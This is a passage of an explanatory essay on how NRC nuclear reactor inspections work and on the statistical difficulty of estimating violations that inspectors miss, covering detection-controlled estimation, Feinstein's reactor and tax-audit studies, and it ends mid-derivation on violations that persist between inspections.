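# Do NRC inspections make nuclear plants safer? The quantitative evidence and the problem of undetected violations

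## How the NRC inspects reactors and what its records contain

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. A reactor's licensee is the company that holds its operating licence and is legally responsible for its safety. The NRC has kept inspectors at the plants since 1977 and publishes reports of what they find. Of the 95 reactors it assessed for 2025, 90 were in the best performance category and five were in the next one down, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

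Those ratings don't show how much inspection contributed to the result. An inspector can record only what somebody has noticed, so a plant with few recorded violations may be well run or may have violations that nobody has seen, and its file would look the same. Any government that stationed inspectors inside another hazardous business, such as a company developing advanced AI, would have the same problem. At the NRC, the problem starts with how defects get into its files, since many never do.

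### Who inspects, and how much they see

A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works at the plant day to day. Residents live nearby, have an office on site and check the plant on nights, weekends and holidays as needed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. Specialists from the regional offices make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, covering subjects such as fire protection, radiation and security.

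*Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the inspection system works. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC expanded the resident inspector programme to at least two inspectors per plant, and by 2013 it was rotating them among plants every seven years. The two-inspector minimum may no longer apply, because the NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026) announced that the agency had rewritten its description of the programme to reflect changes in site staffing.

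Every plant receives the baseline inspection, a set of procedures that inspectors carry out regardless of the plant's record. Plants with worse results also get supplemental inspections, and the NRC sends special teams after unusual events. Inspecting plants more when they are thought to be worse is called targeting. It is sensible policy, but it makes plants harder to compare, because the most heavily inspected plants are also the ones with known problems.

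Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), even baseline inspections cover "only small samples" of a licensee's activities in any area. Inspectors choose a "smart" sample, weighted towards whatever could do most harm, rather than a random one. This helps them find dangerous defects in limited time, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many defects a plant has. The share of valves found out of position, for example, can't be applied to all the valves in the plant, because inspectors chose which valves to check by their judgement of risk rather than at random.

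Licensees do most of the checking themselves. Each runs a corrective action programme, an internal system in which staff log problems and track repairs. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes this kind of work as the primary means by which licensees keep their plants safe. NRC staff audit these programmes. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) allots 90 to 110 hours per site for reviewing seven to nine selected problems a year, and 64 to 81 hours for a team visit every three years.

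Every quarter, licensees also send the NRC performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Inspectors used to have to check a sample of these figures as part of the baseline inspection program. Since September 2026, that check has been optional under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026).

### From a misplaced valve to a finding

Suppose a crew at a nuclear plant services a standby pump, which must start and supply cooling water if the normal supply fails. Afterwards, a worker leaves a valve on the pump's line half closed, although the procedure requires it to be fully open. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines a violation as a failure to comply with a legally binding requirement, so there is a violation from the moment the worker leaves the valve half closed, even if no one knows about it.

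Perhaps nobody ever notices the violation. Months later, another crew may open the valve while lining up the system for a different job, ending the violation without leaving a record of it. Real defects, including serious ones, can also stay hidden. In March 2002, corrosion was found to have eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the head of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The vessel is one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in. Damage on that scale takes years to develop. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes how the discovery led the NRC to re-examine its oversight to learn how such corrosion could have escaped notice.

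If somebody notices the valve, the violation's label in the record depends on how it was found. The violation is licensee-identified if an operator spots the valve on a round and logs it, and NRC-identified if a resident inspector spots it while checking the system's alignment. If the pump fails when operators test it, the violation is self-revealing, meaning that visible trouble with equipment or operations brought it to light.

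The labels don't always show who found a problem first. When a licensee finds a problem but an inspector faults its evaluation, the NRC counts the problem as NRC-identified. In an example an official gave GAO, a pool of oil that a worker comes across beside a diesel generator is a self-revealing problem, even though the licensee's own staff found it. The total also leaves out violations that nobody found. The NRC-identified share of findings is therefore a poor measure of the detection rate, which is the probability that an inspection finds an existing violation.

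The record of a valve problem that the operator logged may also stay in the company's own system. Unless the rules require a formal report, the NRC will learn of the problem only if an inspector happens to pick that entry for review.

Once an inspector does take up the valve, it becomes an "issue of concern" and enters a series of questions set out in the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026). Several answers take it out of the count of findings:

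- **Someone may have acted wilfully.** If a worker falsified the log to show the valve open, the case can move to a separate track, traditional enforcement, which grades violations by severity level. By default the NRC then pursues only that track, so long as the underlying problem would rate as minor or Green.
- **The licensee may not have been at fault.** A performance deficiency requires that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. If the valve left the factory with a misleading position indicator, the second condition may fail.
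- **The requirement may be unclear.** If the plant's licensing documents do not settle how far open the valve had to be, and the matter could not rate above Green, staff may stop work on it when an answer would cost too much effort. They document the closure, but no finding follows.
- **The deficiency may be minor.** It then drops out of the process altogether.

The threshold between minor and more-than-minor deficiencies has the largest effect on what the record contains, and the NRC changed it in May 2026. Inspectors had worked from general questions and a list of worked examples, and the regional offices did not all produce findings at the same rate. The new criteria are more mechanical. For equipment that would limit an accident, they depend on whether the system could still do its job and what it took to establish or preserve that, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance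 Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The same physical error, such as the half-closed valve, can therefore be classified differently. It is minor if enough water would have passed through and nobody needed to repair or recalculate anything. It is a Green finding if engineers had to redo the analysis to show that the flow was sufficient. If the pump could not have done its job, the case may need a fuller evaluation of the risk.

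A finding is a performance deficiency that the NRC has judged more than minor. Green findings have very low safety significance. White, Yellow and Red findings, together called greater-than-Green, are increasingly significant. Nearly all findings are Green. Of more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005, GAO counted 98 greater-than-Green, 86 of them White. The series starts in 2001 because the NRC replaced its oversight system in 2000, and earlier counts are not comparable with later ones.

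The licensee must correct the valve whatever the screening result, but the records differ greatly. A Green finding normally appears in a public inspection report, though GAO explains that the NRC excludes it from its assessment of the plant's performance if the licensee identified it. A minor violation does not routinely appear in a report, and the NRC instructs inspectors and regional managers to leave tracking and trending of minor findings to the licensee. An inspector may therefore get a defect fixed while leaving almost no record for researchers to count later.

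One performance deficiency can cause several violations, so a faulty procedure that left three valves half closed may produce a single finding. Inspectors also record little about what they found in good order. The NRC has them document the scope of an inspection and its substantial negative findings but no positive ones, because it has no objective criteria for judging those. Resident inspectors also don't have to document the scope of the daily rounds they make to keep up with the plant's condition, a duty set out in the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026). As a result, the number of times an inspector checked a valve and found it correctly set is mostly unknown.

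### Three ways inspection could make a plant safer

The simplest way an inspection can make a plant safer is by finding a defect that the licensee then fixes. For example, a resident inspector sees a half-closed valve that should be open, and an operator opens it that afternoon. The gain is limited to what inspectors happen to look at, and it is smaller if the licensee would soon have found the problem anyway.

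Deterrence prevents violations by making people expect to be caught. A crew that expects the resident inspector to come by may check its valves twice, and a company that fears a penalty may pay for better training. Both responses can reduce violations even in parts of the plant that no inspector visits, so an inspection that finds nothing may still have helped prevent violations.

Inspection can also prompt the licensee to look for more problems. After the NRC finds one valve out of place, the plant manager may order a check of every similar valve, and staff may find six more. The NRC tries to encourage licensees to find problems themselves. It leaves Green licensee-identified findings out of its assessments and normally imposes no civil penalty for a violation that the licensee identified and corrected promptly and thoroughly, according to GAO.

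These mechanisms affect the records differently. More searching by inspectors should raise the number of findings at first, then lower it as fewer old defects remain. Successful deterrence lowers the number from the start. A licensee that starts looking harder for problems will log more of them, and perhaps report more events, while its plant is getting safer. A fall in findings could therefore mean better compliance, or equally that inspectors searched less or found a smaller share of the violations that existed.

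In 2026 the NRC decided to cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, after *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed revising the programme. The mechanisms may also differ in how fast they respond to such a cut. Fewer checks immediately reduce the number of defects that inspectors find. Habits that staff formed under years of inspection could take much longer to fade, in which case the first year or two after a cut would not show its full effect.

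### What to measure when accidents are too rare

Damage to the reactor core is the most important outcome, but it is so rare that it is almost useless for testing whether inspections make plants safer. The most serious accident at an American commercial plant is still Three Mile Island, in 1979.

Ten years without an accident would hardly show whether a change in oversight had doubled the risk of one. If, for illustration, each of 95 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, the expected number of accidents in a decade would be 95 × 10 × 0.0001, or 0.095, and the chance of having none would be about 91%. If the risk doubled, the expected number would rise to 0.19, and the chance of having none would fall only to about 83%. A period without accidents would have to last about 315 years to be 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher. Counting foreign accidents,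 such as those at three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, adds a few cases but brings in other designs and other regulators.

Researchers therefore fall back on lesser events, which happen often enough to count.

| Measure | What it counts | Role of the inspector's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams | Rapid unplanned shutdowns of a reactor, whether automatic or started by operators | Practically none |
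| Worker radiation dose | The total of workers' measured doses at a plant over a year | Practically none, though dose rises with the amount of refuelling and repair work |
| Licensee event reports | Events and conditions that NRC rules oblige the licensee to report, generally within 60 days of discovery | Indirect: the licensee decides what to report, but an inspector's discovery can set off a report |
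| Accident sequence precursors | Events or conditions that, by the NRC's calculation, raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million | Partial: risk analysts do the calculation, drawing on event reports and inspection findings |
| Abnormal occurrences | Incidents that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety and reports to Congress each year | Little for the individual inspector, but the agency itself decides what qualifies |
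| Findings | Performance deficiencies that the NRC has judged more than minor | Heavy, from the choice of sample to the screening |

Scrams mostly reflect trouble in equipment that is running, although they look like the most attractive measure because it is clear whether a reactor shut down. The half-closed valve is on a standby pump, so it could stay that way for a year without causing a scram or adding to a worker's dose, but it could matter a great deal if the pump had to start. An event report or a precursor calculation might capture that danger, but only after somebody had found the valve. A measure free of inspectors' judgement would probably miss it.

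## Separating violations that exist from violations that inspectors find

Anyone who studies defects like the half-closed valve has to work with inspectors' findings, and so must jointly estimate how many violations exist and what share of them inspectors find. Detection-controlled estimation is a family of statistical models for this task. Researchers can use them to compare inspectors quite well if the inspectors take turns at the same plants. Estimating the total number of violations, including undetected ones, is much harder, and the estimate often depends on an assumption that can't be tested with inspection records.

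### Why one record fits many different plants

If violations arise at a plant at an average rate of λ (lambda) per inspection period, and inspectors find each one with probability p, they will record an average of λp violations per period. That average is 2 if λ is 10 and p is 20%, if λ is 4 and p is 50%, or if λ is 2 and p is 100%.

The spread of the counts might seem to offer a way out, since some periods produce no findings and others produce several. In the simplest model for counts, the spread doesn't help. Let the number of violations, V, follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The probability that inspectors record exactly d violations is then a sum over every number v that might really be there:

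P(D = d) = Σ [e^(−λ) λ^v / v!] × [v! / (d! (v − d)!)] × p^d (1 − p)^(v − d), for all v ≥ d

The first bracket is the probability that the plant has v violations, and the rest is the probability that inspectors find exactly d of them. After taking (λp)^d / d! outside the sum, what remains adds up to e^(−λp), so:

P(D = d) = e^(−λp) (λp)^d / d!

This is another Poisson distribution, in which λ and p appear only as a product. All three plants above would have no findings in about 14% of periods, one finding in 27%, and so on. More years of data would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate λ from p.

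A quantity is identified if the data, under stated assumptions, can determine its value. Here the data identify only the product λp, not λ and p separately. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) reaches the same result for factory quality control and adds that counts from two inspectors who independently examine the same items would separate λ from p.

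Comparisons between plants can also mislead because the regulator spends more time inspecting plants that worry it. Suppose every 1,000 hours of inspection prevents one equipment failure a year. A well-run plant that would have 3 failures without inspection gets 1,000 hours and has 2. A troubled plant that would have 8 gets 3,000 hours and has 5. A researcher comparing the two sees 2,000 extra hours alongside 3 extra failures and may conclude that inspection does harm. Recorded violations would be even more misleading, because the extra hours also make inspectors more likely to find violations at the troubled plant.

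Deterrence can make a thorough inspector look worse than a careless one, because crews take more care when they expect a thorough inspection. Suppose the thorough inspector finds 60% of violations and the careless one finds 40%. If crews commit 5 violations per period under the thorough inspector and 10 under the careless one, the thorough inspector records 3 violations and the careless one records 4.

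### Two equations for one record

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Detection controlled estimation* (1987). Feinstein (1989) applied it to more than a thousand NRC inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, and the paper *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) presented the general method. In the simplest version, the inspector either records a violation on each visit or doesn't.

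The first equation gives the probability that a plant has a violation as F(xβ), where x is a list of plant traits, such as age and reactor type, and β is a list of weights to estimate. The function F turns the weighted sum of the traits into a probability between 0 and 1.

The second equation gives the probability that an inspector finds a violation, if one exists, as G(zγ). The vector z contains traits of the inspector and the visit, such as years of experience and hours on site, γ contains their weights, and G is another curve. The model assumes that inspectors never record a violation that isn't there.

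A recorded violation therefore requires both steps:

P(recorded) = F(xβ) G(zγ)

A visit has no recorded violation either because none existed, with probability 1 − F, or because one existed and the inspector missed it, with probability F(1 − G). The total probability is 1 − FG. Suppose violations exist on 50% of visits and inspectors find 60% of them. Inspectors then record a violation on 30% of visits. The other 70% consist of the 50% with no violation and the 20% with a violation that inspectors missed, so about 29% of visits with no recorded violation actually had one. An ordinary regression would treat all visits with no recorded violation as clean.

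To fit the model, a computer searches for the β and γ that make the actual record most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood:

Σ ln(FG) over visits with a recorded violation + Σ ln(1 − FG) over visits without one

The version for counts replaces the probability of a violation with a rate, λ(xβ). By the derivation above, recorded violations then follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ(xβ) G(zγ). Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. *Gains, Claims and Pains* (Cohen 2007), a thesis on workplace safety, analysed 1,963 planned inspections of American paper and packaging plants by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Inspectors cited an average of 2.75 serious violations per visit. A Poisson distribution with that mean would also have a variance of 2.75, but the actual variance was about 15. Cohen therefore used a negative binomial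 distribution, which lets the underlying rate differ between sites for unexplained reasons.

Writing separate equations for violations and detection isn't enough to tell the two apart. If x and z list the same traits and F and G are the same curve, the equations can be swapped without changing any prediction. An analyst could learn that inspectors record more violations at old plants, but not whether old plants break more rules or are easier to inspect.

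The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some trait affects one equation and not the other. The inspector's identity is a natural candidate, because sending a different inspector can change which violations are found that day but shouldn't change which ones already exist. Researchers can give each inspector a separate weight in γ, called an inspector effect, which measures how much that inspector finds compared with colleagues at similar plants.

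Other exclusion restrictions are less convincing. Cohen's model assumed that the length of a case affected only detection, and the model was not identified without that variable. But as Cohen acknowledged, a case may last longer because the inspector found many violations or because the firm appealed. The final model estimated an average of 6.0 violations per inspection and a detection rate of 51%, but the reliability of both figures depends on the assumption about case length.

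### Two inspectors at the same plants

Suppose inspectors A and B rotate over the same plants, and the order of their visits has nothing to do with the plants' condition. Inspector A records a violation on 30% of visits and inspector B on 15%. Write v for the share of visits on which a violation exists, and a and b for the two detection rates. Then:

v × a = 0.30 and v × b = 0.15

Dividing the second equation by the first removes v and gives b/a = 0.5, so inspector B finds violations at half the rate of inspector A. This follows without assuming the shape of any curve.

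The record only sets limits on v, the share of visits where violations exist, and a, the share of violations Inspector A finds. Inspector A can't find more than 100% of violations, so v must be at least 30%. Violations can't exist on more than 100% of visits, so a must also be at least 30%. Within those limits, every pair of values with a product of 30% fits the record equally well.

| Inspector A's detection rate | Inspector B's detection rate | Visits on which a violation exists | Violations B misses per 100 visits |
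|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 15 |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 35 |
| 30% | 15% | 100% | 85 |

Replacing inspector B with inspector A would turn up 15 more violations per 100 visits in all three rows, so a regulator could decide whether to retrain B without knowing which row is true. The regulator would need to know that to work out how many violations remain undiscovered, because B could be missing as few as 15 or as many as 85 per 100 visits.

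### Fixing the level with a curve

Plant traits can appear to reveal the true level of violations. Suppose the plants are divided into three equal groups by age, and inspector A records violations on 12% of visits to the newest group, 30% of visits to the middle group and 48% of visits to the oldest. The average is still 30%, but the range of possible detection rates is slightly narrower. Inspector A must find at least 48% of violations, because otherwise the oldest plants would need a violation rate above 100%.

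Now assume that age affects violations but not detection, and that the probability of a violation follows a logistic curve, so each equal step in age multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor. If inspector A found every violation, the odds in the three groups would be 0.14, 0.43 and 0.92. These rise by a factor of 3.1 and then 2.2, so the curve doesn't fit. It fits only if inspector A finds 60% of violations. The true rates are then 20%, 50% and 80%, which give odds of 0.25, 1 and 4, so each step multiplies the odds by four.

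The model has produced a single answer, but the answer came from the curve. Other curves give exactly the same recorded rates with different levels:

| Assumed shape of the violation curve | Inspector A's detection rate | Violation rates, newest to oldest | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 60% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 50% |
| Complementary log-log, an S-curve that nears 100% more abruptly than it leaves zero | about 51% | 24%, 59%, 95% | 59% |
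| Logistic, but levelling off at 80% | 75% | 16%, 40%, 64% | 40% |
| Straight line | anything from 48% to 100% | from 25%, 62.5%, 100% down to 12%, 30%, 48% | from 62.5% down to 30% |

Data on more age groups could help distinguish the first two curves, but would never distinguish the plain logistic curve from the one that levels off at 80%, because the record depends only on the product of the ceiling and the detection rate. An 80% ceiling with 75% detection gives the same product, 0.60, as a 100% ceiling with 60% detection.

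Feinstein knew of this danger and later worked through a case in which both curves are exponential, in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). In that case, researchers can estimate only the product of the average violation rate and the average detection rate, though they can still estimate how traits raise or lower each one. Feinstein's 1990 paper had concluded that, among the usual curves, this double-exponential case is the only one in which the two rates cannot be separated. Cohen showed that this claim was too strong by giving counterexamples, including straight lines. As a rule of thumb, Cohen recommends a variable that takes at least three values, affects only one of the two equations, and enters it through a suitably curved function such as the logistic.

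Ecologists have argued over the same point, because a wildlife survey records only the animals that somebody saw. In 2015 Knape and Korner-Nievergelt showed that surveys with a single visit to each site yield only relative numbers of animals if detection follows an exponential curve, or a logistic curve with an unknown ceiling. In *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015), Sólymos and Lele accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that the method is useless. They replied that every statistical method depends on assumptions nobody can fully verify, and that most of the curves researchers use in practice meet the condition for identification.

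That defence is weaker for inspections. Researchers often use a curve, but that is no evidence that plants follow it, and ceilings are quite plausible. Some violations leave nothing for an inspector to see, however long the visit, and some plants lack the equipment that a given rule covers. Sólymos and Lele note that even with the right curve, the method may need very large samples if the curvature is slight.

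### Fixing the level with a perfect inspector or outside data

A researcher could instead assume that the best inspector misses nothing. Suppose inspector A reports violations on 30% of visits and inspector B on 15%. If A finds every violation, violations exist on 30% of visits and B finds half of them. This assumption is simple, but if it is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. If A finds only 70% of violations, the true violation rate is about 43%.

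Surveys that count animals along a line rely on a similar assumption, that observers see every animal on the line itself. *A foundation for the distance sampling methodology* (2025) proves that if this holds, observers can estimate the total population without assuming a particular curve for how detection falls with distance. The assumption usually holds for animals on land but can fail at sea, where a whale may be diving as the ship passes overhead. Similarly, even the best inspector at a reactor may be unable to see inside a closed component.

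Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding tax examiners and using their results to calibrate everyone else's. Without such a test, the model in effect identifies the "best" examiners from the data. The estimated detection rates for these examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model.

Outside data can determine the violation rate more directly. If separate evidence, such as a second inspection or a test with planted defects, showed that inspector A finds 60% of violations, the violation rate would have to be 50%, whatever the curve.

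*A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) estimates what share of American listed companies break accounting rules. It uses cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, brought from 2004 to 2010. These cases show how often firms both cheat and get caught, so estimating all cheating required outside information. The researchers assumed that the regulator discovers 30% of misconduct on average, and that firms with more press coverage are more likely to get caught. They concluded that no more than 15% of firms engaged in misconduct. They also reported that this figure depended largely on the assumed discovery rate and on a cap they placed on any firm's probability of cheating.

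A natural experiment gave a similar range. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, other auditors went over its clients' books again. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used what those auditors found to estimate the prevalence of fraud at about 5% to 15%. Hahn and colleagues note the agreement but don't treat it as strong confirmation, since studies that make similar assumptions about discovery tend to reach similar answers.

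### The tax version

The yes/no model assumes that an inspector who finds anything has found everything. This assumption is unrealistic for tax returns, where an examiner may spot a false deduction but miss hidden income. Feinstein therefore replaced it with a model of fractional detection, in which one equation describes how much income a taxpayer hides and the other describes the fraction that the examiner finds, from none to all.

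An examiner who records $1,000 of hidden income may have found all of $1,000, half of $2,000 or a tenth of $10,000. The likelihood of recording $1,000 is the sum of the probabilities of all such combinations of amount hidden and share found. If the examiner records nothing, the taxpayer either hid nothing or hid income that the examiner missed.

The data came from audits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carried out to measure compliance, covering 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985 in four districts. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, and the model included a separate effect for each of them. Before any adjustment, the share of returns on which these examiners found evasion ranged from 25% to over 90%. According to the model's estimates, much of that variation came from the examiners rather than the taxpayers they audited.

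Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of all evaded income. Estimated total evasion was 1.94 times the detected amount for 1982 and 1.96 times for 1985, with a margin of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 either way. For individuals who filed returns in 1982, this implied $47 billion of lost tax, give or take $7.8 billion.

The IRS's own estimate was $46.2 billion, based mostly on a 1976 exercise in which examiners reviewed some returns a second time, using information about the taxpayers that ordinary auditors didn't have. They found a considerable amount of evasion that the first review had missed. Two different methods had produced nearly the same number, and Feinstein took this as good reason for more confidence in both.

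The close match with the IRS figure depended partly on which version of the model Feinstein chose. Assuming that examiners catch all false deductions hardly changed the multiplier for 1982, which became 2.01, but raised the one for 1985 to 2.77. When Feinstein modelled hidden income and false deductions separately, the estimated detection rate was somewhat lower for deductions, although auditors generally believe it is higher because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein also warned that the absolute detection rates were less reliable than comparisons between examiners.

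The study's evasion equation also couldn't separate people's inclination to cheat from their fear of getting caught, because the IRS kept each taxpayer's chance of an audit secret.

### False citations and the choice of inspector

The model's estimates depend on its assumption that inspectors never record a violation that isn't there. Suppose violations exist on only 20% of visits. Inspector A finds 90% of them but also wrongly records violations on 15% of the other visits, which makes 18 + 12 = 30 recorded violations per 100 visits. Inspector B finds 55% and wrongly records violations on 5% of the other visits, which makes 11 + 4 = 15. These totals are the same as before, but the true violation rate is 20%, below the 30% that looked like a firm minimum. Inspector B's detection rate is also 61% of A's, rather than the 50% the model implies.

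Hahn and colleagues avoid this problem by defining cheating as anything the regulator would act on if it knew about it, so every firm that gets caught has cheated. A researcher could define NRC violations in the same way. But inspectors also differ in where they draw the line between minor and more-than-minor problems. An inspector who writes up borderline cases would still appear to detect more than a colleague who saw the same problems and didn't write them up.

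A model can allow for both missed violations and false citations. *Type I and type II error probabilities in the courtroom* does the same for wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions, and found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants both to be convicted when innocent and to be acquitted when guilty. Similarly, an inspector who misses more real violations may also cite more violations that don't exist, and the two errors would partly cancel in the totals. Such models need further assumptions because they have to estimate another unknown from the same record.

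The way managers assign inspectors to plants can bias the model's estimates as much as false citations can. Suppose inspectors A and B are equally good and each finds half of all violations. If managers send A to difficult plants, where violations exist on 60% of visits, and B to easier ones, where they exist on 30%, A will record violations on 30% of visits and B on 15%. The model would wrongly estimate that B is half as effective as A. Including plant traits in the model helps only if those traits capture what the managers knew when they assigned the inspectors.

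An inspector who has reason to suspect a plant may also look harder. Feinstein's tax study tested for this by allowing the unexplained parts of its evasion and detection equations to be correlated. The best fit had a correlation of 0.8, meaning that examiners found a larger fraction of the evasion when people had hidden more than their visible traits would predict. Examiners' detection rates were also closer together in this version, between 40% and 70%, so some of the apparent differences in skill probably came from the cases they handled.

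Rotation removes the problem of assignment, but deterrence can still distort the comparison. The calculation for A and B assumed that v was the same for both. If crews take more care when A is due, violations might exist on 40% of A's visits and 50% of B's. A's 30% would then mean a detection rate of 75% and B's 15% a rate of 30%, so A would be two and a half times as effective as B, not twice. NRC residents stay at one plant for years, which gives crews time to learn what a particular inspector checks.

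### How arbitrary are the assumptions?

In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, a study of French reactors, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) make a more general criticism of Feinstein's reactor work. They write that its identification depends on strong assumptions about the distribution of unobserved influences, and that these assumptions are "rather arbitrary" because no economic theory guides them.

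The objection is about the choice of curve. In models like Feinstein's, a violation occurs when a plant's visible traits and its unobserved influences, such as a tired crew, together cross a threshold. The shape of F depends on how the unobserved influences are distributed, and it is a logistic curve only if they follow a logistic distribution. Nobody has a theory of these influences precise enough to choose between distributions, and in the example of the three age groups that choice moved the average violation rate from 50% to 59%.

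In a simulation, Hahn and colleagues fitted a two-equation model to 2,000 artificial cases in which they knew the true probability of cheating. The model assumed straight-line effects and normally distributed influences. When the data met those assumptions, it was more accurate than the researchers' own, more cautious method. But its estimates were badly wrong when the true effects rose and fell in waves. The cautious method did better there, though the researchers had given it the correct detection rates and conceded that incorrect ones could have misled it just as badly.

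Bizet and colleagues are therefore right about estimates of the level, but their objection applies much less to comparisons between inspectors who rotate over the same plants. The finding that inspector B detects half as much as inspector A did not rely on any distribution. It relied on the rotation, on the absence of false citations and on crews behaving the same way for both inspectors. A researcher can investigate each of these conditions.

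To estimate the level of violations, Hahn and colleagues recommend stating the assumed detection rate and repeating the calculation with other values to show the uncertainty. If separate evidence suggested that inspector A finds between 50% and 80% of violations, the violation rate would lie between 37.5% and 60%. That range is wide, but readers who doubt it can see which assumption to dispute.

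## Feinstein's study of over a thousand reactor inspections

Feinstein's 1989 paper on NRC inspections, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, examines which plants break the rules more often, how plants rank against each other, how much inspectors differ in what they catch, and whether the violations they miss are associated with serious events. When Bizet and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017, they knew of only three papers on how economic incentives affect nuclear safety and compliance, and Feinstein's was the oldest by more than 20 years.

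### Which plants broke the rules

Feinstein's sample covered 17 plants in two NRC regions, according to *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), a draft report for the NRC. That is an average of roughly 60 inspections per plant.

Feinstein fitted Poisson models of how many violations occur in each inspection period and binary models of whether any occur. A binary model ignores the difference between one violation and six, but it is less sensitive to inspectors who split one faulty procedure into several violations.

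The plant variables, as Nichols and colleagues list them, were:

- the bond rating of the plant's principal owner, as a measure of how much money the company could spend on complying
- past NRC sanctions, against the plant itself or the industry at large
- the type of reactor, either a boiling water reactor, which sends steam from the reactor straight to the turbine, or a pressurised water reactor, which makes its steam in a separate loop
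- the plant's age, because staff may learn from experience

Feinstein expected poorer companies to commit more violations, but neither financial distress nor past sanctions had a detectable influence on current noncompliance. Reactor type did have an influence, and Feinstein thought this suggested that the variety of American plants might matter for the industry's safety, especially in comparison with other countries. In France, for example, a single company runs every power reactor.

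The result for reactor type is weaker than one would expect from a sample of a thousand inspections. A plant's reactor type never changes, so the comparison is between two groups totaling 17 plants. If one group had eight plants and one of them was so badly run that it had three times the usual number of violations, it alone would raise the group's average by 25%. One type of reactor may also be easier to inspect, or subject to more rules that an inspector can check on a walk through the plant.

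The small sample also makes it hard to conclude much from the lack of a financial effect, since an owner's bond rating usually changes slowly. The effect of sanctions is also hard to judge because the NRC penalises plants it has caught breaking rules, and those plants probably started out worse. If a fine led a plant to cut its violations from six per period to four, comparing it with a plant that had never been fined and always had four would show no effect, although the fine had worked.

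Bizet and colleagues found that closer local monitoring in France made plant managers report more events, and they write that this agrees with Feinstein's findings on compliance. Feinstein's result for sanctions doesn't support that reading. But the two studies don't necessarily conflict, because monitoring is different from punishment, and reporting an event is different from obeying a technical rule.

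### How much inspectors differed

Ho's *Does peer review work?* cites a study of forty NRC inspectors, almost certainly Feinstein's, in which the share of violations each inspector found ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

Low detection rates are plausible, because a plant has far more requirements than anyone can check. Ho quotes an NRC section chief who likened the endless supply of new rules to an "alligator mouth" and the limited capacity to deal with them to a "hummingbird stomach".

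Chance probably accounts for some of the range. If the forty inspectors had shared a thousand inspections equally, each would have done 25. If there were an average of two violations at each inspection and every inspector detected 30% of them, each would expect to find 15. By luck, the lowest of the forty would typically find about 7 and the highest about 24, so their apparent detection rates would range from 14% to 48% even though they were equally skilled. The reported range is wider than that, so the inspectors probably did differ, but the two extremes are poor guides to how good the best and worst inspectors were.

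The way the NRC assigns inspectors could account for more of the gap between them. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, used American plant data and found that the NRC disproportionately sends less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices. If remote plants also differ in how well they comply, differences between plants may appear in a model as differences between inspectors. In Feinstein's tax study, the gap between examiners narrowed once the model allowed for hidden differences between their cases, and the gap between NRC inspectors could narrow in the same way.

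Feinstein also aimed to rank plants, and differences in detection rates between inspectors can distort a ranking. If an inspector who detects 60% of violations records three per visit at one plant, and an inspector who detects 25% records two per visit at another, the first plant looks worse, but the estimated numbers of violations are five and eight. Correcting the ranking requires only the inspectors' relative detection rates. If both true rates were half as high, the estimates would be 10 and 16, and the second plant would still have 60% more violations.

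The ranking depends on inspectors visiting more than one plant. If one inspector worked only at the first plant and another only at the second, their counts would not show whether the plants or the inspectors differed. Specialists who travel around a region can make plants comparable, even when no single inspector has visited both. If inspector A has been to plants 1 and 2, and inspector B to plants 2 and 3, then plants 1 and 3 can be compared through plant 2. Comparing plants in different regions is harder if few inspectors cross the boundary. The comparison then depends on the plant variables, and therefore on the "rather arbitrary" assumptions that Bizet and colleagues criticise.

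### Violations that last until someone finds them

Feinstein also extended the models to allow for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. A half-closed valve stays that way until someone opens it, whereas a missed hourly fire patrol ends when the hour does. A researcher who ignores persistence will count a violation that began in January but went undetected until June as new in June, so a plant can seem to get worse only because a better inspector has arrived.

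A simple version shows how this works. In every period, a plant's staff commit n new violations, all of which last until an inspector finds them. If S violations exist just before an inspection, and the inspector finds a share p of them, the number before the next inspection is:

S(next) = (1 − p) × S + n

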